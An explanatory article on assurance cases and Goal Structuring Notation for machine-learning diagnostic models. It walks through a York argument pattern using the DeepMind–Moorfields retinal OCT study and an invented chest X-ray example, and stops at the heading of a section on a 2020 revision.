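# Assurance argument patterns for machine-learning components in medical diagnosis

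## Safety cases, their notation and diagnostic models

A safety case is a reasoned argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a defined use in a defined setting. In Britain, the companies that build or run nuclear plants and petrochemical sites must submit one to their regulator, and the practice has since spread to some medical devices and hospital software. Safety cases and security cases are both kinds of assurance case, which the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines as an argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system, service or organisation will work as intended for a defined application in a defined environment.

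Writing such an argument takes a lot of work, and similar systems tend to need similar arguments, so engineers write argument patterns, which are templates with placeholders for the facts of a particular system. In 2019 Picardi, Hawkins, Paterson and Habli, of the University of York, published a pattern for machine-learning models that help to diagnose patients. To follow it, readers need some familiarity with safety cases, a graphical notation for drawing them, and a few terms from diagnostic testing.

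### From rules to arguments

Safety regulation began with rules drawn from accidents. Investigators worked out what would have prevented a disaster, and regulators made that practice compulsory. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, points out that such rules cover only failures that have already happened, and become less useful as new systems differ more from old ones.

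In 1972 a British government committee under Lord Robens proposed that whoever creates a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulators should set goals and leave the methods to industry. A chemical-plant accident at Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, an accident at Seveso in Italy released dioxin in 1976, and an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 in 1988. Lord Cullen's inquiry into Piper Alpha recommended safety cases for offshore installations, and Britain then required them. According to Rushby, reportable accidents in the UK offshore industry fell by more than 75% within a decade. Much else changed offshore after Piper Alpha, so safety cases may not account for the whole fall. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reviews practice in six British industries and cites studies that found little evidence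 for safety cases as a tool of regulatory oversight.

Safety cases began to include explicit arguments when engineers had to account for computers. In the late 1970s, British engineers were preparing the safety case for an American reactor design whose emergency shutdown system relied on computers. Safety cases at the time were narratives about a design and its rationale, and the engineers had no good way to fit computers into them. They began to require an argument that explained how the evidence met the safety goals. Developers of learned models are in a similar position now, with a new technology and little settled practice to draw on.

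In a safety case, the manufacturer chooses the evidence and must explain in writing why it is enough. With a compliance checklist, the manufacturer instead claims safety by meeting standards that the regulator has named. Such a standard lists the evidence to produce but mostly omits the drafting committee's reasons for considering it sufficient. Rushby's main example is DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, which set 71 objectives for the most critical software and give no explicit rationale for them. The guidelines have a good record. In 2015 Rushby knew of no serious airliner incident that investigators had traced to faulty software, as opposed to faulty requirements for the software. But that record covers only fairly similar systems and development methods.

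A test report is only one item of that evidence. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) lists ways in which software tests can fail to support the claim that rests on them. The test cases may miss part of the safety requirement, the testers may have run a different version of the software, or the results may have been corrupted before analysis. Even a faultless report does not establish which errors matter or what harm they could do. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) identifies this gap in clinical AI, where developers often examine a technical property such as overfitting (good results on the training data that do not carry over to new data) without tracing its effect on patients. A safety case must explain how such properties affect patients.

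Safety arguments are mostly inductive, meaning that the premises, if true, strongly support the conclusion but do not guarantee it. Rushby notes that there is no generally accepted way to measure how strong this support is, so evaluators must rely on judgement. Safety cases can also become mere paperwork, a problem that *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) tries to remedy by changing how people write them.

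### Terms for diagnostic accuracy

A learned diagnostic model is trained on examples to turn a scan or other patient data into a diagnostic output, such as a score for the likelihood of a disease. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual formal description in its account of AMLAS, a six-stage York method that pairs each stage of development with an argument pattern. The training set consists of n pairs, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is an input, such as the pixel values of an X-ray, and each y is its label, such as "collapsed lung" or "no collapsed lung". An unknown function f connects inputs to labels. Training adjusts the parameters of another function, h, to reduce a measure of error called the loss, until h approximates f. The aim is for h to generalise, which means it also works on patients whose data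 were not used in training.

To check this, developers hold data back. They use a validation set to compare candidate models and tune their settings. Since those choices also fit the model to the validation set, they need fresh data, the test set, for a final measurement. "Development data" below means the data developers use to train and tune a model, and "verification data" means data that someone keeps from them for an independent check of the finished model. A test set the developers have already studied does not count as verification data. Clinical researchers, however, often use "validation" to mean testing a finished model on new patients.

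An invented example will help explain the remaining terms. A hospital wants a model that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays from its emergency department and moves suspicious ones to the top of the radiologists' queue. The test set contains 450 X-rays that show a collapsed lung and 1,000 that do not.

The hospital first needs a reference standard, which is the method used in the test to decide which group each X-ray belongs to. Here it might be the agreed reading of two radiologists, with a CT scan where one exists. For a cancer, it might be a biopsy. Every accuracy figure measures agreement with the reference standard, so if the radiologists overlook small collapses, a model that overlooks the same ones is scored as correct.

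Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model correctly flags:

sensitivity = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model correctly leaves unflagged:

specificity = true negatives / (true negatives + false positives)

If the model flags 423 of the 450 X-rays with a collapsed lung, its sensitivity is 94%. If it leaves 850 of the other 1,000 unflagged, its specificity is 85%.

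Sensitivity and specificity both depend on a threshold. The model gives each X-ray a score, and the hospital decides how high a score must be to count as suspicious. A lower threshold catches more collapsed lungs but raises more false alarms. Plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 minus specificity) at every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic curve. The area under the curve, or AUC, is 1 for a model that perfectly separates patients with the condition from those without it, and 0.5 for one that does no better than chance. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient from the first group scores higher than a randomly chosen patient from the second, counting ties as half. AUC is useful for comparing models, but on its own it is weak evidence for a safety argument, because it summarises performance across all thresholds and the hospital uses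 only one.

### Goal Structuring Notation

Early safety cases were long documents in ordinary prose. In 1995 Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, whom Rushby quotes, reported that they had always had to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases to find the argument, though it was often convincing. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at York in the early 1990s, shows the argument as a diagram.

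The current edition of the GSN standard is version 3, published in May 2021. Earlier versions appeared in 2011 and 2018. Adelard, which makes a widely used commercial tool for drawing GSN diagrams, also lists version 3 as the latest on its *Goal structuring notation* page.

The notation has six main elements. A goal, drawn as a rectangle, is a single claim that can be true or false, such as "The model's sensitivity on portable X-rays is at least 90%". The top goal is the conclusion of the whole argument. More specific goals appear below it, and the evidence appears below them.

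A strategy, drawn as a parallelogram, describes the reasoning that leads from a goal to the goals beneath it. For example, the strategy "Argument over each type of X-ray machine" divides the claim by machine type without adding another claim.

A solution is a reference to an item of evidence, such as a test report or a hazard analysis. Its symbol is a circle. Its text is a noun phrase because the claim the evidence supports belongs in the goal above.

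The other three elements supply background. A context element sets the scope of a claim or strategy, or points to a document that does. It might name the hospital department or define "collapsed lung". An assumption, an oval with the letter A, is a statement that the author deliberately leaves without support. A justification, an oval with the letter J, gives the reason for including a claim, wording it in a certain way or choosing a strategy. A context or assumption applies to the entire argument below the element it is attached to, so one doubtful assumption near the top of a diagram can weaken everything beneath it. A justification applies only to the element it is attached to.

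Two kinds of link join the elements. "Supported by", a line with a solid arrowhead, runs from a goal to the strategy, goals or solutions that support it, and from a strategy to its goals. "In context of", a line with a hollow arrowhead, runs from a goal or strategy to a context, assumption or justification. The links must not form a loop, because a claim would then help to support itself.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) lets authors go straight from a goal to its sub-goals without stating a strategy, and justifications are also optional. Rushby objects that different readers may then supply different reasons for the same step. The Safety-Critical Systems Club acknowledges that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true. The diagram does help people who disagree identify exactly which part they dispute.

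The main alternative to GSN is Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), which Adelard developed. *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* (Rhodes, Boland and colleagues, 2010) matches the two notations node by node. GSN's goals are claims in CAE, its strategies are arguments, and its solutions are evidence. CAE's arrows point in the opposite direction to GSN's, from the evidence up towards the claim. Rushby sees the larger difference as one of emphasis, with CAE users putting more into the written justification of each step, while a GSN diagram conveys the overall structure. The York work on learned models uses GSN.

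### Turning an argument into a pattern

A pattern keeps the structure of an argument and removes the particulars. Curly brackets mark what the user has to fill in, as in "{learned model} detects {condition}". Filling them in with the facts and evidence of one system is called instantiation.

Two marks at the bottom of an element show what work remains. One means "to be instantiated", because the element still contains a placeholder. The other, a hollow diamond, means "to be developed", because the element still lacks supporting argument or evidence. An element can carry both. Symbols on the links show how the structure can vary. A solid ball marks a branch to repeat as often as necessary, for instance once per hazard. A hollow ball marks an optional branch, and a solid diamond marks a choice between branches.

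Here is a small pattern for the X-ray example, with the hospital's version beside it.

| Element | Template | Filled in |
|---|---|---|
| Goal G1 | {Learned model} detects {condition} well enough for {intended use} | The X-ray model detects collapsed lung well enough to order the radiologists' queue |
| Context C1, for G1 | {Description of operating environment} | Emergency department, adult patients, one fixed and two portable X-ray machines |
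| Context C2, for G1 | "Well enough" means a sensitivity of at least {minimum} on every {subgroup} | "Well enough" means a sensitivity of at least 90% on every type of machine |
| Assumption A1, for G1 | {Reference standard} identifies {condition} correctly | Two radiologists, with a CT scan where one exists, identify collapsed lung correctly |
| Strategy S1, under G1 | Argument over each {subgroup} | Argument over each type of X-ray machine |
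| Justification J1, for S1 | {Reason for choosing these subgroups} | Patients often lie down for portable X-rays, which makes a collapsed lung harder to see |
| Goal G2, under S1, one per subgroup | Sensitivity of {learned model} on {subgroup} is at least {minimum} | G2a: Sensitivity on fixed-machine X-rays is at least 90%. G2b: Sensitivity on portable X-rays is at least 90% |
| Solution, under each G2 | Left to the user | Sn1: test results, fixed machine (285 of 300 found). Sn2: test results, portable machines (138 of 150 found) |

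In the template, G2 is marked as both uninstantiated and undeveloped. Once the hospital has filled in "portable X-rays" and "90%", the goal is instantiated but still undeveloped, because the claim is now precise but has no support yet. The test results complete the branch. The strategy is also useful because sensitivity is 95% on the fixed machine and 92% on the portables, a difference hidden by the overall figure of 94%.

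Filling in a pattern's blanks is easier than judging whether the pattern suits the system, and Paterson and colleagues warn that careless reuse of an argument can be dangerous. The GSN standard therefore requires more than a diagram. A pattern's author should also describe its intent, when it applies, what work remains after someone has used it, and its known pitfalls. Rushby argues that an author can state quite precisely when a single step of reasoning is sound, but much less precisely when a whole pattern is, and favours giving users a list of critical questions to consider. For the X-ray pattern, one question would be whether some forms of the condition are more urgent than others. A model could reach 90% by finding the large collapses while missing a rare kind that kills quickly, and the table would not show this.

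### Assurance claim points

The hospital's argument is now complete in form, but a sceptical reader could still doubt most of it. The reader might ask whether 150 portable X-rays are enough, whether machine type is the right way to divide the patients, and whether anyone checked the description of the department. Authors have to record the answers somewhere, and they used to put them in the same diagram as everything else.

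Hawkins and colleagues argued that a typical safety case combines two arguments, one about risk and one about confidence. The risk argument covers which hazards the system has and how its design or use controls them. The confidence argument covers why anyone should believe the evidence and reasoning. When authors mix the two, they can justify including almost anything that might bear on safety. The document becomes long and rambling, necessary steps go missing, and weak ones are hard to spot. Hawkins and colleagues proposed restricting the safety argument to claims about the system and its hazards, and putting the reasons for confidence in a separate argument.

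The assurance claim point (ACP), drawn as a small black square with a label, connects the two. It marks an assertion in the main argument that needs backing from a confidence argument. Hawkins and colleagues distinguished three kinds of assertion, all of which appear in the X-ray example. The ACP on the link from G1 to S1 concerns the inference that adequate results on each type of machine together establish adequate detection. The ACP on the link to C1 concerns whether the description of the department is the right context and free of mistakes. The ACP on the link from G2b to the test results concerns whether those results are trustworthy and support the claim.

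A confidence argument has to persuade a sceptic that there are grounds for believing the assertion, that its author has identified the remaining gaps in knowledge, and that those gaps are tolerable. Hawkins and colleagues call such a gap an assurance deficit. They judge each deficit by how likely the missing evidence is to count against the claim and how much that would weaken the rest of the argument.

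On portable X-rays, the model found 138 of 150 collapsed lungs, a sensitivity of 92%, which is above the minimum. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 87% to 95%, so the true sensitivity could well lie below the 90% that G2b claims. The main diagram shows the claim and its evidence but not this uncertainty, which a confidence argument at that ACP would have to address. The hospital might collect more portable X-rays, or it might change how it uses the model and send every portable X-ray to the front of the queue whatever its score. Hawkins and colleagues allow for both kinds of remedy, as well as changes to the system's design and additional independent evidence in the safety argument. They accept that nobody can close every gap, and that people writing a large safety case may have to choose which assertions receive a confidence argument.

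They support the separation with reasoning, a hypothetical insulin pump and what they call preliminary experience of clearer and smaller arguments, so the case for it is plausible but lightly tested. Version 3 of the GSN standard nevertheless adopted it by adding ACPs, which it allows on elements as well as links. In the standard's version of the insulin pump example, an ACP on the context element covers whether the pump's design document is trustworthy, and one on the link covers whether that document is the right one to cite, since a patient might have altered the pump.

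Rushby agrees that reasons for confidence should stay out of the main argument, but would keep ACPs only where evidence connects to a claim. In his view, an ACP on an inference duplicates a justification. An ACP on a context has no purpose if the context only explains what a term means, as the safety researcher Graydon recommends, because such an explanation cannot be true or false.

The dispute matters for a diagnostic model because much depends on its context. C1 describes a department that has one fixed and two portable machines and treats adults, but the department might buy a different scanner or start to admit children. If C1 only defines the words "operating environment", the hospital's diagram doesn't include the claim that the real department still matches the definition, and the author must add it as a goal or an assumption. If C1 carries an ACP, the check belongs in the confidence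 argument there.

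## The retinal-scan study and the argument it left implicit

The York pattern grew out of a real system for reading eye scans, which the London AI company DeepMind built with Moorfields Eye Hospital. In *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*, De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018) reported that the system recommended referrals about as accurately as the hospital's best specialists. Their paper is a research report and doesn't attempt an assurance case, but it contains most of the parts of one. Researchers at York later drew those parts as a diagram to see how well they fit together as an argument.

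The system reads optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans. OCT resembles ultrasound but measures reflected near-infrared light instead of sound, and produces a detailed three-dimensional image of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Clinicians at Moorfields use these scans to sort new patients into four groups: "urgent", "semi-urgent", "routine" and "observation only". Urgent patients have abnormal blood vessels growing beneath the retina, as in "wet" age-related macular degeneration, and can lose sight quickly without treatment. Semi-urgent patients have certain kinds of swelling, often from diabetes.

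### Two networks

De Fauw and colleagues split the task between two neural networks, whereas many image classifiers go from picture to answer in one step. The segmentation network turns the scan into a tissue map by labelling every point as one of 15 classes, which include healthy tissues, signs of disease such as fluid, and artefacts such as a blink. The classification network receives only this map, not the scan, and estimates a probability for each of the four referral decisions, along with ten diagnostic labels such as "macular hole".

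To train the segmentation network, ophthalmologists outlined the tissues by hand on 877 scans, marking only three to five of the 128 slices in each. The trained network then produced maps for 14,884 scans from 7,621 patients. The classification network learned from those maps and from the diagnoses and referral decisions the team had already labelled for these patients. All of these scans came from one type of Topcon scanner.

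Some parts of a scan are too blurred for anyone to be sure which tissue they show. The team therefore trained five copies of each network, with different random starting weights and a different order of training examples. Each scan yields five tissue maps, and each map goes to five classifiers, so the final answer is an average of 25 classifier outputs. The five maps agree where the image is clear, and a clinician can use a viewer to see the alternatives where it is blurred.

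### The comparison with experts

The main test used 997 patients who were not in the training data. Graders set the reference standard, which the paper calls the gold standard, by reading each patient's full records, including what doctors learned after the first visit, and working out which referral the patient should have had. The system chose the wrong referral for 55 patients, an error rate of 5.5%.

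Four retina specialists and four optometrists from Moorfields judged the same cases twice, first from the scan alone and later with a photograph of the retina and clinical notes added. From the scan alone, the two best specialists had error rates of 6.7% and 6.8%, not significantly different from the system's. The other six experts did significantly worse than the system, with error rates from 10% to 24.1% according to the review *Artificial Intelligence and Ophthalmology*. The experts improved with the extra information, and five then performed about as well as the system, which still had only the scan. The other three remained significantly worse.

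An error rate counts every mistake equally, although sending an urgent patient home is far worse than seeing a healthy one too soon. De Fauw and colleagues reported that the system never recommended observation only for a patient who needed urgent referral. The review says the system made no errors in the urgent group, which is more than the paper claims. De Fauw and colleagues also assigned penalty points to each type of mistake, based on their clinicians' judgement. For urgent patients, the points roughly matched the weeks of treatment time lost, up to a maximum of 100. The system's average penalty was lower than any expert's.

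### A change of scanner

Next the team tried the system on 116 patients scanned with a Heidelberg Spectralis, whose images have higher contrast. The segmentation network wrongly labelled the sharper detail as additional layers of the retina, and almost half of the referral decisions were wrong. The team then added 152 hand-marked Spectralis scans to the training data and retrained the segmentation network, leaving the classification network unchanged. A small feasibility study on a third scanner, a Zeiss Cirrus, followed the same steps.

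| Scanner | Hand-marked scans added for adaptation | Scans tested | Referral error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topcon (original) | None | 997 | 5.5% |
| Heidelberg Spectralis, before adaptation | None | 116 | 46.6% |
| Heidelberg Spectralis, after adaptation | 152 | 116 | 3.4% |
| Zeiss Cirrus, before adaptation | None | 61 | 16.4% |
| Zeiss Cirrus, after adaptation | 6 | 61 | 9.8% |

The recovery on the Spectralis is impressive because it required no new scans with referral labels. But the 3.4% error rate represents only four errors in 116 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 9%. Five specialists who had the photographs and notes each made between two and four errors on the same patients. These results are not evidence that the system works better on the Spectralis than on the Topcon.

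### The study redrawn as an argument

In *Perspectives on Assurance Case Development for Retinal Disease Diagnosis Using Deep Learning*, Picardi and Habli (2019) represented the study in GSN, using only the reasoning and evidence in the original paper. They made one diagram for each network.

The top goal is that the classification network matches or exceeds expert performance when it receives tissue maps. Two subgoals cover the comparison on scans alone and the comparison in which experts had more information. Both rest on one solution, the referral results. Context elements describe the network, the training, validation and test data, the reference standard and the experts' years of experience.

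The diagram for the segmentation network has more branches. Its top goal is that the network creates detailed tissue maps that people can interpret. Four goals sit below it: the maps agree with hand-drawn ones where the scan is clear, the five copies offer plausible alternatives where the scan is unclear, clinicians can readily view the maps, and the maps do not depend on the type of scanner. Picardi and Habli marked the goal about viewing as still to be developed because it was unclear how far clinicians would accept this way of showing results.

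They extracted a preliminary pattern from the two diagrams. It has one performance claim supported directly by performance evidence, and six context elements: the setting, the benchmark, the machine-learning technology, and the training, validation and test data. For the retinal system, the pattern amounts to "the system refers patients as well as experts do, because it made 55 errors in 997 cases", plus a description of where those numbers came from. The description helps a reader ask questions but does not answer them, since naming the 997 patients in a context element gives no reason to think that future patients will resemble them.

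Picardi and Habli limited the claims to the Moorfields referral pathway. They noted that their argument does not directly address patient safety, so it is an assurance case but not a safety case.

In the segmentation diagram, Picardi and Habli support the goal that the maps do not depend on the scanner by citing an AUC of 0.9921 for the Topcon and 0.9993 for the Spectralis. In the original paper, these figures measure how well the complete system, with both networks together, separates urgent patients from all others. This is one of the decisions that the second network makes.

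The evidence therefore supports the goal only indirectly. If the system separates urgent patients well on both scanners, the maps must contain enough information for that decision. They could still have errors that do not affect it, such as a misplaced boundary that matters only for routine conditions. The Spectralis figure is also based on only 34 urgent patients. A direct test would compare the network's maps with hand-drawn maps on each scanner, or compare maps of the same eye from both scanners. De Fauw and colleagues print selected slices beside the experts' drawings but give no overall rate of agreement.

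The fall in errors from 46.6% to 3.4% is better evidence, because the team changed only the segmentation network between the two measurements. But it supports a narrower claim than "device-independent", because the adapted network has a separate input branch for each of the two scanner types and learned from examples of both. The study shows that the segmentation stage can be adapted to a second scanner with modest effort, and the Cirrus results show that a new scanner does need adaptation.

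### Six gaps for an assessor

Later in 2019, the York group expanded the preliminary pattern into the full one, which adds an argument for each of six matters that the implicit argument leaves unsupported: the clinical setting, the benchmark, the choice of model, the training and validation data, the test data, and the development process. The group did not call these gaps faults of the study. A research paper has to show that a method works, but an assessor deciding whether a hospital should rely on it will have further questions about the study's details.

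The clinical setting is the operating environment in which the performance claim has to hold. The scans came from 37 scanners at 32 Moorfields sites in and around London, a broad base for a single hospital trust. The team matched the four referral decisions to Moorfields practice and acknowledged that referral pathways differ around the world. It excluded conditions with fewer than ten cases. It also excluded scans too poor to interpret, reasoning that staff would normally retake them. An assessor would ask whether staff at the intended site do retake them, what happens to a patient with one of the rare conditions, and who acts on the recommendation.

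The study's benchmark used a reference standard to determine which referrals counted as correct and the experts' error rates to determine how many mistakes were acceptable. All the experts worked at Moorfields, with between 2.5 and 21 years of experience, and even with full information all eight agreed on only 63.5% of cases. "As good as an expert" could therefore mean several different things. Comparing the network with experts on scans alone is fair to the network but less relevant to patients, because clinicians in practice also have the notes and the photograph. Picardi and Habli leave open whether matching people is an acceptable basis for a safety claim at all, or whether developers should weigh risks against benefits.

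De Fauw and colleagues give more support for their choice of model than many studies do. They also trained a single network to go straight from scan to referral, and it had the same 5.5% error rate. Since two networks were no more accurate, the case for them rests on easier adaptation to new scanners and on a tissue map that clinicians can inspect. The Spectralis results support the first reason. The second is weaker, because nobody tested whether seeing the map helps clinicians catch the system's mistakes, and the map does not explain how the classification network gets from tissues to a referral.

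Labels for the 14,884 training scans came from an automated search of clinical notes, with ophthalmologists and optometrists reviewing the scans. Three junior graders labelled the 993 validation scans, and a senior specialist settled disagreements. Only the test patients had their full records reviewed. The paper lists 7,621 patients in the training set and 927 in the validation set, a total of 8,548, but elsewhere gives 7,981 for the two sets combined. Perhaps the team counted some patients under more than one referral category. If instead some patients had scans in both sets, the validation results would look better than they should. The test patients were a separate group, so the headline result does not depend on which explanation is right.

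The test used 997 patients, more than the 553 the team had calculated it needed to estimate sensitivity and specificity to within five percentage points. The four referral groups were nearly equal, with 230 to 266 patients each, so a clinic with a different mix could see a different overall error rate from the same system. All the patients attended the same hospital trust during the same years as the training patients, between June 2012 and January 2017, so the test provides little evidence about other hospitals or later periods. A newer Moorfields dataset, described in *Rapid Access Macular Screening and Evaluation*, starts on 1 February 2017, the day after the study's data end. It could provide later test patients, but again from one trust and the same two makes of scanner.

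De Fauw and colleagues kept the 997 test patients out of training, but they do not describe an independent party holding the scans back, so an assessor could not assume that these were verification data in the strict sense. For the Spectralis, the team measured the system on the 116 test patients, saw it fail, adapted it and measured it on the same patients again. The team made its design choices on a separate validation set, which lessens the problem, but a new group of patients would have made the second result more convincing.

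A similar ambiguity affects the segmentation network. The paper lists 224 hand-marked scans as a validation set, which the team used to choose the network's settings, but describes the same scans as a test set in the captions to its example images. If both descriptions are right, the published examples come from data that had already influenced the design.

The preliminary pattern has no element for the development process, although that process affects every other element. An assessor would want to know which version of the software produced the results, how the team checked its code, and who could change the data. The paper describes the networks and their training in enough detail for others to attempt a replication, but the code relies on proprietary components that the company could not release. Pearse Keane, the Moorfields ophthalmologist who led the collaboration, later said that what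 such a project has at publication is experimental code and a dataset. He told Jones (2025), in *The human driving AI in ophthalmology*, that developers must rewrite the code before clinical use so that every line is reliable and documented.

### What became of the system

In 2018 Moorfields Eye Hospital expected clinical trials and regulatory approval to follow. Its *DeepMind Updates* (2019) record that the hospital would have free use of any approved product for five years, and that it transferred its agreements to Google Health in 2019. In February 2025 Keane told Jones that the algorithm was still not in routine use.

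By then, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2025) had tested the model outside the hospital. In *Teleophthalmology versus standard of care for community optometry referrals of retinal disease*, they ran it on scans that high-street optometrists had taken of patients with suspected retinal disease. It could process images from only 204 of 396 participants. In deciding whether to refer a patient at all, it had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 20%, so it recommended referral for four in five of the people who did not need one. Few participants were in that group, so the specificity is uncertain (95% confidence interval 8% to 37%). For urgent referrals, sensitivity was 74% and specificity 90%.

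These results bear on two of the six gaps, the clinical setting and the benchmark. In a fuller account of the trial, *Tele-ophthalmology-enabled and artificial intelligence-ready referral pathway for community optometry referrals*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2025) explain that the model supported only two of the scanner manufacturers found in optometry practices, and that 30% of the images from those two had an unsuitable size or format. The benchmark was a reference standard set by clinicians, who considered medical history and patients' preferences, whereas the model applied fixed rules to the scan. When the researchers later judged the model against its own referral rules, every referral it had recommended was correct.

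## The Picardi pattern, element by element

Like the preliminary pattern, the full pattern that Picardi, Hawkins, Paterson and Habli published later in 2019 has a single performance claim supported by test results, with background information at the sides. It adds an assurance claim point (ACP) to five of the background elements, so an author has to argue that the benchmark and the test data are good enough rather than just name them.

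### The main claim

The top claim has four placeholders:

{learned model} satisfies {property} to {required level of performance} in {operating environment}

The property is what the model should do, such as recommend the correct referral. The required level of performance is the figure the model must reach, and the operating environment is the clinical setting where it must reach that figure. For the invented X-ray model, the claim would be that it detects collapsed lungs with a sensitivity of at least 90% in one hospital's emergency department.

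An author needs a separate copy of the claim for each property, because the benchmark may change with the property. De Fauw and colleagues checked the retinal system's referral decisions against patients' full records. They checked its additional diagnoses, such as macular hole, against a majority vote of the eight experts, which they called a silver standard. The system's AUC was above 96% for each of these diagnoses, but the experts who voted were also being compared with the system, and the team acknowledged that this biased the comparison against the system. A claim about macular holes would therefore need its own argument for the benchmark.

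The main diagram links the claim to the performance evidence with no strategy or sub-goals in between. This keeps the diagram short but leaves nearly all the reasoning to the confidence arguments, without which the diagram is little more than a labelled test result.

The five elements with an ACP are the operating environment, the benchmark, the model, the development data and the test data. The development process has no ACP of its own and is included under the model. It was also unsupported in the retinal study's implicit argument.

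### The five confidence arguments

The author has to show that the description of the operating environment is accurate and includes everything that could affect how well the model works in the clinic. Some of these details are easy to miss. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of models that predict deaths among COVID-19 patients in intensive care, which are highly sensitive to each hospital's admission criteria. These criteria vary with demand and capacity, so a description of the unit could go out of date within a week even if nobody changed the model or the equipment. According to the same guidance, the description for cancer screening should record how closely an independent clinician checks the model's output.

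The benchmark's reference standard and the judgement about how many errors are tolerable both need support. In the 2021 guidance, Hawkins and colleagues suggest that limits on acceptable risk can come from an existing system, established safety standards, or the views of experts and users. These sources may give different limits. For the retinal system, the existing system is the Moorfields clinic, which is a more demanding comparison than experts who see only the scan.

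In 2019, the York group left the arguments for the operating environment and the benchmark to a wider assurance case for the clinical system. This was reasonable because a company that trains a model seldom decides how a hospital organises its referrals or how many errors patients should accept. But the pattern therefore gives the least detail where the retinal system later had the most trouble, in the trial with high-street optometrists.

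The argument for the model has two branches. The development strategy branch has to show that the developers chose a suitable type of model and trained and tuned it to fit the task. The required features branch covers characteristics besides accuracy that the clinical use requires. The usual example is interpretability, or how far people can understand the basis of an output, for which Ward and Habli (2020) gave a separate pattern in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*. Not every use requires it. A clinician who has to accept or reject a recommendation may need to see what it is based on, but a model that only reorders the radiologists' queue may not need to be interpretable.

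The development data and the test data use the same sub-pattern, filled in separately for each. It contains two claims, that the requirements on the data are right and that the data meet them. Separating these claims is useful because a dataset can easily meet a poor requirement. If the hospital in the X-ray example asked only for 1,000 images, then 1,000 images from the fixed machine would be enough, but they wouldn't show how the model performs on portable X-rays. The requirements may also differ between the two datasets. Developers may want extra examples of a rare disease for training, but a test that estimates performance in a particular clinic should have that clinic's mix of patients.

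### The pattern filled in for the retinal system

The published retinal study provides most of the main claim and much less of the confidence arguments.

| Part of the pattern | Content for the retinal system | State |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model | Five segmentation and five classification networks, with averaged outputs | Filled, except for a choice between two settings |
| Property | Recommends the correct one of four referrals | Filled |
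| Required level of performance | Error rate comparable to the best retina specialists | Open: no fixed limit |
| Operating environment | New patients in the Moorfields retinal pathway, with Topcon scans | Filled for the study, open for any later use |
| Performance evidence | 55 wrong referrals among 997 patients | Filled |
| Argument for the environment | Exclusion rules and their reasons | Mostly open |
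| Argument for the benchmark | Review of full records; eight Moorfields experts | Open: whether matching experts is safe enough |
| Argument for the model: development strategy | Comparison with a single network; tuning on a validation set | Mostly filled |
| Argument for the model: required features | Tissue map that clinicians can view | Open: no stated requirement and no test with clinicians |
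| Argument for the development data | Scan counts, exclusion rules and labelling method | Requirements mostly open |
| Argument for the test data | At least 553 patients needed, 997 used | Filled for size, otherwise mostly open |

When naming the model, the author has to say which set of scaling factors the hospital will use and cite results for that set. The classification networks give a probability for each of the four referrals, and the system multiplies these by four scaling factors before it picks the highest. De Fauw and colleagues tuned one set of factors to balance accuracy against the penalty points for harmful mistakes, and a second set to minimise penalty points alone. Changing the set changes the referral for some patients.

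The required level of performance is harder to fill in because the team compared the system with experts without setting a limit for it to meet. They calculated that an expert's error rate would have to be below 3.9% or above 7.3% to differ significantly from the system's 5.5%. The best two specialists' error rates fall inside that range, but failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than showing that the system is no worse. A rough calculation that treats the two error rates as independent suggests that the system could be anywhere from about one percentage point worse than the best specialist to about three points better. An author could use the same results to defend a limit such as two points worse, if somebody with clinical responsibility had chosen it before the test.

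The team removed only three cases from the test set because the scan had too little signal, and kept others of poor quality. Even if the system had referred all three wrongly, its error rate would have risen only from 5.5% to 5.8%. Another exclusion rule narrows the operating environment more. For patients in the urgent and semi-urgent groups, the study included only scans taken before treatment began, so the claim does not cover a follow-up clinic, where many patients would already be having injections.

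The study gives an author plenty of material on development strategy. The team chose the networks' settings on validation data, and tried some common ways of preventing overfitting in the segmentation network but dropped them because they did not help. The team also measured how the error rate changes with the number of networks, and found almost no difference between four copies of each and five. It made these measurements on the 997 test patients, which would have been a problem if the results had guided the design, but the team took the number five from earlier research.

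The tissue map becomes a required feature if the hospital relies on it for safety. De Fauw and colleagues suggest that a clinician could look at the map and discard a recommendation when a blurred scan has produced obvious nonsense. That would be a useful safeguard, but an author who cites it needs to state what clinicians should be able to spot and then test whether they spot it.

The only numerical data requirement is a minimum of 553 test patients. An author would have to reconstruct the other data requirements from what the team did, and some questions come up only when someone writes a requirement down. For example, patients in the training and validation sets averaged 69.5 years old, while test patients averaged 63.1. This difference may be harmless, since the team chose the test patients to represent people arriving with new visual problems. But age-related macular degeneration is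 a major cause of urgent referrals, and a requirement on age would have required someone to explain the difference.

### Support for the 2019 pattern

The York group derived the pattern from three published studies and examined only the retinal one in detail. Because the pattern has that study's structure built into it, a good fit between the two is weak evidence for the pattern. The validation the group reported consisted of feedback from a clinical-safety audience. People with that background can tell whether an important element is missing, so their approval is some evidence that the pattern is complete. It does not show that an assurance case written with the pattern reveals more problems than one written without it. Testing this would require asking people who had no part in writing the pattern to use it in an assurance case for a diagnostic system whose faults the organisers already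 knew, then counting the faults they found.

The pattern is also limited because its claim is worded in terms of performance. A model can reach its required performance and still endanger patients if the metric gives harmless and dangerous errors equal weight.

### The 2020 revision

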